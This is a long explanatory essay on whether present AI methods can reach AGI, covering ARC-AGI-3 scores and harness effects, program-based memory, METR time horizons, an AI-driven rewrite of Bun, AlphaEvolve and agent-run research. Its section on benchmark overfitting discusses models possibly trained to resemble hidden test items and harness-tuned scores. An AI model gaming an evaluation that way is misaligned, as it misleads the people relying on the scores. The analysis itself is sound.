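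The designers tried to make each game new. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably shared too many ideas. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it the first time they saw it.

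The 2025 preview ranked players by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, which is enough for a lot of blind trial and error. The full version scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets about 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model won 60% of the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score.

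| Model | When released in 2026 | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize doesn't publish the 55 semi-private games, but it tests companies' models on them over the internet, so there is a small risk of leaks. The scoring also became a little easier after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 in March, when the standard was the second-best of the ten people. By April the standard was roughly the median of those who finished the level, and Opus 4.6's score was 0.50%. That change is far too small to explain the rise to 62.7%.

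Astra's records of its games are closer to direct evidence of new representations than its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra made up a shorthand for each game as it played. In a game with coloured bars that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan three changes in order, with numbers for the colours. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a small library for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

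Nobody gave Astra the notation or told it to divide the game that way. But it was trained on text about thousands of video games, in which routes, combat and patrols are common ideas. Astra seems to have chosen the concepts that suited the game and found a compact way to write them down. That is a large part of building a representation, though inventing new concepts would be a further step.

### Two scores on one day

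When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%. The two scores came from different harnesses (the software that passes information between a model and its task).

Astra's weights stay fixed during play, so the harness has to store whatever the model learns about a game. The standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote and discarded the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning between moves and to condense the conversation when it got long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

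| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, and the run that scored 62.7% cost more, at $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

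The simplest explanation is that Astra could work out the games under both conditions but kept losing its conclusions under one of them. A player can't always tell which details will matter later, and any left out of the notes have to be discovered again. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved, as one would expect if Astra had less to rediscover. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, when retained reasoning and compaction raised its score to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with 7.8% in the official harness. However, the tripling in the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) fits much better with the 13.3% that Sol scored on the easier public games.

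So memory outside the network can matter as much as a new generation of model. It is harder to tell what form that memory should take. The adapter changed both how much Astra kept and how the software condensed it. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little reasoning to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so something else in the adapter must have helped. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with these features, which would put it at a disadvantage without them. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the preserved reasoning, so it might consist of ordinary sentences, shorthand or something else. A test of data structures would keep the information the same and change only how the system stored it, but this experiment compared keeping more information with keeping less.

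People also disagree about which score counts. Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports both. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the games would require, which is a reason to make the model manage its own notes. But a person's memory is part of the person, and nobody would ask human players to forget their reasoning after every move. Either way, scores should be compared only with others from the same harness, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%.

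### Storing a game as prose or as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, came closer to testing data structures. In their system, an LLM writes its understanding of a game as a program that predicts what the player will see next, given the current situation and an action. The software replays every move so far and reports where the program would have been wrong. The LLM corrects the program, then uses it to search for a plan without using up moves in the real game. While the plan runs, the software compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first difference.

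They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the longest public games and changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Program not checked against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Plan continues after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. Prose can store the same rules, but a computer can't run it. In one level, the player has to move and turn pieces so that their connectors meet without any pieces overlapping. The agent with prose notes kept going back over the rules about connectors and took 1,219 actions, while the agent with a program listed the arrangements that the rules allowed and took 279.

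Continuing after a wrong prediction lowered the score by more than 20 points, though, so knowing when to stop and rethink seems to have mattered at least as much as the form of storage. Ten games are also a small sample.

The advantage of programs may grow with experience. Zeng and colleagues had Astra explore a three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms for 36 hours. After about 20,000 actions, its program was 2,012 lines long, while a version that kept notes in prose had 6,133 lines of them. Early on, the Astra that wrote programs had learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the software had condensed its conversation at least 20 times, it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room of ice, and every step went as predicted.

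With Claude Fable 5, the system scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. ARC Prize doesn't accept public games as a measure of progress towards AGI, because developers can adjust a system to games they have seen. It cites a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that their system also improved results in the maze and on *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public text games with the system and 11 without it.

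Other researchers are trying looser forms of storage. The agent in *VISTA* (2026) keeps its lasting conclusions in one file of notes and its rough work in another, and is instructed to revise both as the evidence changes.

### DreamCoder's growing library

The rule about ice was useful in another room of the same maze. A system that met many different problems would need to carry concepts from one to the next. Kevin Ellis, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues built DreamCoder, published in 2021, to do this, starting from a small library of basic functions. It repeats three steps:

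1. It searches for programs that solve a batch of problems, with a neural network suggesting which functions to try.
2. It looks for pieces that the solutions share, and makes a piece into a new library function if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. It trains the network on the problems it has solved and on "dreams", which are extra problems that it makes by running random programs from the library.

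Suppose three solutions each contain the same 12 steps for finding shapes, for a total of 36 steps. If those steps become a library function, the library holds the 12 steps once and each solution uses one step to call the function, for a total of 15. This saves 21 steps, so DreamCoder adds the function. If only one solution used those steps, adding the function would raise the total from 12 to 13, so DreamCoder would not add it.

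The largest-shape puzzle now takes 3 steps instead of 14. With 101 functions to choose from, there are about a million candidates instead of 10^28. Adding 900 functions that never helped would undo some of this gain by raising the number of candidates to a billion.

New functions can also build on earlier ones. In a test with lists of numbers, DreamCoder learned a function for finding the largest number, used it to build one for finding the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same sorting program in the original language would have taken more than 10^72 years. DreamCoder clearly made the concepts it needed, stored them and used them in its search.

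However, DreamCoder has trouble getting started. To discover the function for finding shapes, it must first solve a puzzle that uses this function, and without the function that solution is still 14 steps long. DreamCoder needs easier problems that lead up to the hard one, just as reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed.

LLMs largely remove that difficulty because they have already learned a vast number of functions. In 2025 Eric Pang combined an LLM with a growing library of programs from earlier ARC puzzles, and gave the LLM the most promising ones with each new puzzle. His system scored about 77% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle cost about $4, and it needed far fewer attempts than Greenblatt's. PoE-World, also from 2025, describes an environment with many small programs and combines their predictions, so it can revise one program without rewriting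 the rest. TheoryCoder plans with abstract actions before it works out the details, and in a 2026 paper by Zergham Ahmed and colleagues, an agent learns the abstractions as well.

These successors solve harder problems than DreamCoder could, but it is more difficult to tell what they have invented. DreamCoder started with a known set of functions, so researchers could see exactly what it had added. When an LLM writes a function for finding shapes, it may be reproducing one of the thousands that people have published.

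### Abstraction or practice for the test

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have overfitted the first two versions of its ARC benchmark, whether or not their developers intended it. A laboratory can have a model write new puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these, the model will find hardly any puzzle in the hidden set very different from one it has trained on. As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle it received as a grid of numbers. The model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching ARC's usual colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model's training data included ARC data, but not how much that helped it.

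ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because its hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests the company may have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a game with common mechanisms, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Across the whole set, it improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

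Astra's results on DiG-bench are some evidence on the other side. It won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with none of Schema's tools. The games consist of short strings of letters and symbols, so practice on coloured grids would not help directly, though practice at discovering rules might. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different complaint, that Astra's high scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's account doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored higher with retained reasoning and compaction.

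Supporters of present methods can reply that the human players had a head start too, having handled objects and played games since childhood. On this view, performance on games the player has never seen is what matters, and Astra did better than people on those. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way, and acknowledges that it was mistaken.

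Chollet's formula, though, divides by all of a system's relevant experience, including the practice, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. A model that trained on a million similar games and one that trained on none would get the same score if they made the same moves, even though the second would be far more intelligent by his definition. Outsiders can't do the full calculation for Astra because OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

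ARC-AGI-3 also cannot test for concepts that nobody has had before. Its designers used only ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and pursuit, to be fair to people from any background, and they wanted people to be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation, where a system would have to find the problem as well as the concepts for solving it.

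## Whether skill at software engineering can supply what is missing

If today's AI systems lack an algorithm that AGI needs, they might be able to write it, since any such algorithm is a program. A system that was good enough at programming could produce its own replacement, and present methods plus enough compute would then lead to AGI indirectly.

Programming also used to be the clearest example of an ability that fast hardware didn't provide, but that example has become much harder to use. By the early 2020s a gaming card could match some estimates of the brain's speed, yet nobody could describe a large program to a computer and get the program back, so sceptics could fairly say that something other than hardware was missing.

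### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures programming ability by time horizon, a method it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the work is, not how long the AI takes, which is usually much less.

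Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. METR fits curves of this kind.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The imaginary model's 80% horizon is only a quarter of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is under three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks could change them a lot. But it finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so 80% reliability on longer tasks seems to arrive later rather than never. If both horizons doubled every seven months, this model's successors would do four-hour tasks 80% of the time after 14 months.

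Repeated attempts help less than they would if their outcomes were independent. Five independent attempts at a four-hour task, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would do little for the tasks it always failed.

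*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the leading 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least three doublings from o3 in about a year.

METR could not give a more exact figure, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because hardly any of its current tasks are longer than that. To find where a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails, and it was running out of them. Figures below 16 hours are rough too. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks and about three and a half hours on the larger set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

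A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can do two days of anybody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. The people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to fields such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. Horizons in those fields have also grown exponentially, but they start from very different levels.

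### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript, and until 2026 most of it was written in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they translated it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

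Sumner isn't a neutral source, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own installation of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it runs on the Rust version of Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it. One of them found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory while a library was still using it.

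Claude then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and could run on either version. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

Three engineers working for a year put in more than 5,000 hours, hundreds of times METR's 16 hours. But METR wouldn't count the port as one task of that length, because it excludes work that people could split into independent pieces, and much of the port could be done file by file. The pieces still had to work together. Rewrites by people often go badly for that reason and because the original keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

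This port was unusually suitable for AI because the old program already determined what the new one should do. The old program supplied the data, and the tests supplied the objective. Sumner made the decisions that no test could check, such as whether to port Bun at all and whether to keep its design. He also stepped in when the process broke down. Early on, several copies of Claude were undoing one another's work, and he had the instructions changed to stop them.

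### More code, but few more releases

Most programming tasks have no earlier version of the program to copy. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents to 180%.

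The number of projects rose by only 50%, and Demirer and colleagues found just 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

Their explanation is that someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two contribute equally at first and economists' standard formula for such cases applies, multiplying the AI's part by 2.8 would raise output by 24%, and increasing it without limit would raise output by only 26%.

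*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found a similar gap with different data. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%, and only experienced developers clearly benefited.

AI laboratories have the same difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the company's bottleneck. Claude also did most of the reviewing for the Bun port, which suggests a way around this. But a reviewer of the port only had to find differences from a working program, while reviewing a new learning algorithm includes judging whether the idea is good.

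### How AlphaEvolve searches over programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how far programming skill can go when a computer can do that judging. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. AlphaEvolve repeatedly picks a promising program from its collection and gives it to a Gemini language model, along with some other programs and their scores. Gemini proposes changes, the evaluator scores the result, and the better programs go into the collection.

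This is an evolutionary search with a language model in place of random mutation. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, but many of a language model's changes make sense, so the search wastes far fewer attempts.

One discovery was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64, and the best earlier method of this kind, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, uses 49. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and it sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23%. The faster calculation shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%, so AlphaEvolve slightly improved the training of the models it runs on.

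People had looked for a better method than Strassen's for more than 50 years, so search of this kind can find things that are new to everyone. But people chose the problem, and a program can easily score each answer by counting multiplications. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many similar experiments. In one, agents reportedly beat a human record for training a small language model quickly, which a program can also score.

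### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents would do without such a score. They found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent tried to answer each paper's central question, and researchers from each team then reviewed the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was trained on.

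The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. In the second project, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining 110 building a case that no good detector of this type existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

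The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts later did. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred, although this agent spent too fast instead of too slowly.

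Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Several of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Other models have since overtaken both of those tested, and Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of the stronger one, Claude Fable 5, to do this sort of research.

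AI-written papers have done better elsewhere. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues reply that such reviews are close to random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. These problems are a good reason to prefer the method Kirgis and colleagues used, but it needs many more trials.

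### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more encouraging figures, all of them self-reported. Anthropic's scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL5 on none of it.

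Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how people and AI had done the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Even if those ratings are fair, the share of tasks reaching AL4 could have risen quickly with little change in ability if many tasks were just below that level in February. We also can't tell from the 26% figure who made the few decisions that mattered most.

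OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI also claimed GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. They add that the 81-page document describing the model doesn't mention this.

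One of Anthropic's figures is closer to measuring research judgement. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, Anthropic compared choices of the next step in research sessions, and its best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If this is right, models are improving at something many people regard as a human strength. But the agents in the rejected papers also took many sensible next steps in directions they should have abandoned.

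People's impressions of how much AI helps them are poor evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but a laboratory's staff could still misjudge how much the tools help them.

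### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would keep progress accelerating without more researchers or chips. Automating all the research would not guarantee continued acceleration, because good ideas get harder to find. The AI's usefulness has to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

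They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%, which is enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. A rough calculation based on engineers' reported gains from AI gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

Over ten points, productivity would have to rise about fourfold to keep up, and AI would supply a factor of about 2.4. The laboratory would have to make up the remaining factor of 1.7 by hiring people or buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon, but they stress that both numbers are very uncertain.

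They also describe how an acceleration could stall. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by only 45%. Further improvements to that process can save at most another 5% of the original cost. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on one calculation became a gain of only 1% overall. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If AGI needs a new architecture, the loop might be weakest at finding it.

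### Whether present systems can invent their successors

Some sceptics believe that present architectures can't reach AGI and can't invent the architectures that would. Sarma and colleagues describe this view as holding that breakthroughs in areas such as world models need creative leaps that current systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make them first. The opposing camp sees no principled reason for scaling to stop working and expects small improvements to be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a loop in which models that are good at coding and research produce the next generation of models. On his account, the successor could come from a long series of ordinary improvements.

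No general principle prevents a system from producing something more capable than itself. Evolution produced people without understanding anything, and Levin search would eventually find any program whose output it could check. The sceptics' claim therefore has to be about what is possible with a realistic amount of compute, and whether it holds depends on how much compute it takes to recognise a good idea. The table shows how many candidate designs a laboratory could test with the compute that trained Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

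| Smallest training run that reveals a better design | Designs it could test |
|---|---|
| One H100 chip for a day at full speed | 3 million |
| GPT-3's training run (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) | 1,600 |
| GPT-4's training run | 25 |

A search like AlphaEvolve's could succeed without much insight if it had three million trials, but with 25, somebody has to know which designs are worth trying. Laboratories already use most of their research compute for such trials. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Faster programming doesn't reduce the compute these experiments need. Some missing abilities would also be especially slow to test. For example, a laboratory may have to let a system work for several months to find out whether it can learn a job over that time.

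The rejected papers support the sceptics, because the agents failed at judging ideas, not at writing code. Reinforcement learning may not easily correct this, since important new architectures are rare and there would be few successes to reward. But many of the agents' failures, such as dropping an idea after one weak test or stopping with money left, look like habits that training could change. The agents' AI reviewers already recognised weak work. If they can also recognise good work, laboratories could use them to score attempts at research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because neither paper was good, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

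People could also supply the leap and leave the engineering to AI. A researcher with a new idea for a learning algorithm could have agents build and test it in days, as Sumner did with his port. That could bring AGI sooner even if AI never produced an original idea. But it would not show that a known algorithm was enough, because a person would have supplied the missing part.

A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 2017 and see whether it could invent the transformer. If it did, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics, as long as no later text had leaked into the training data. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the training data would contain much less about neural networks than today's models are trained on.
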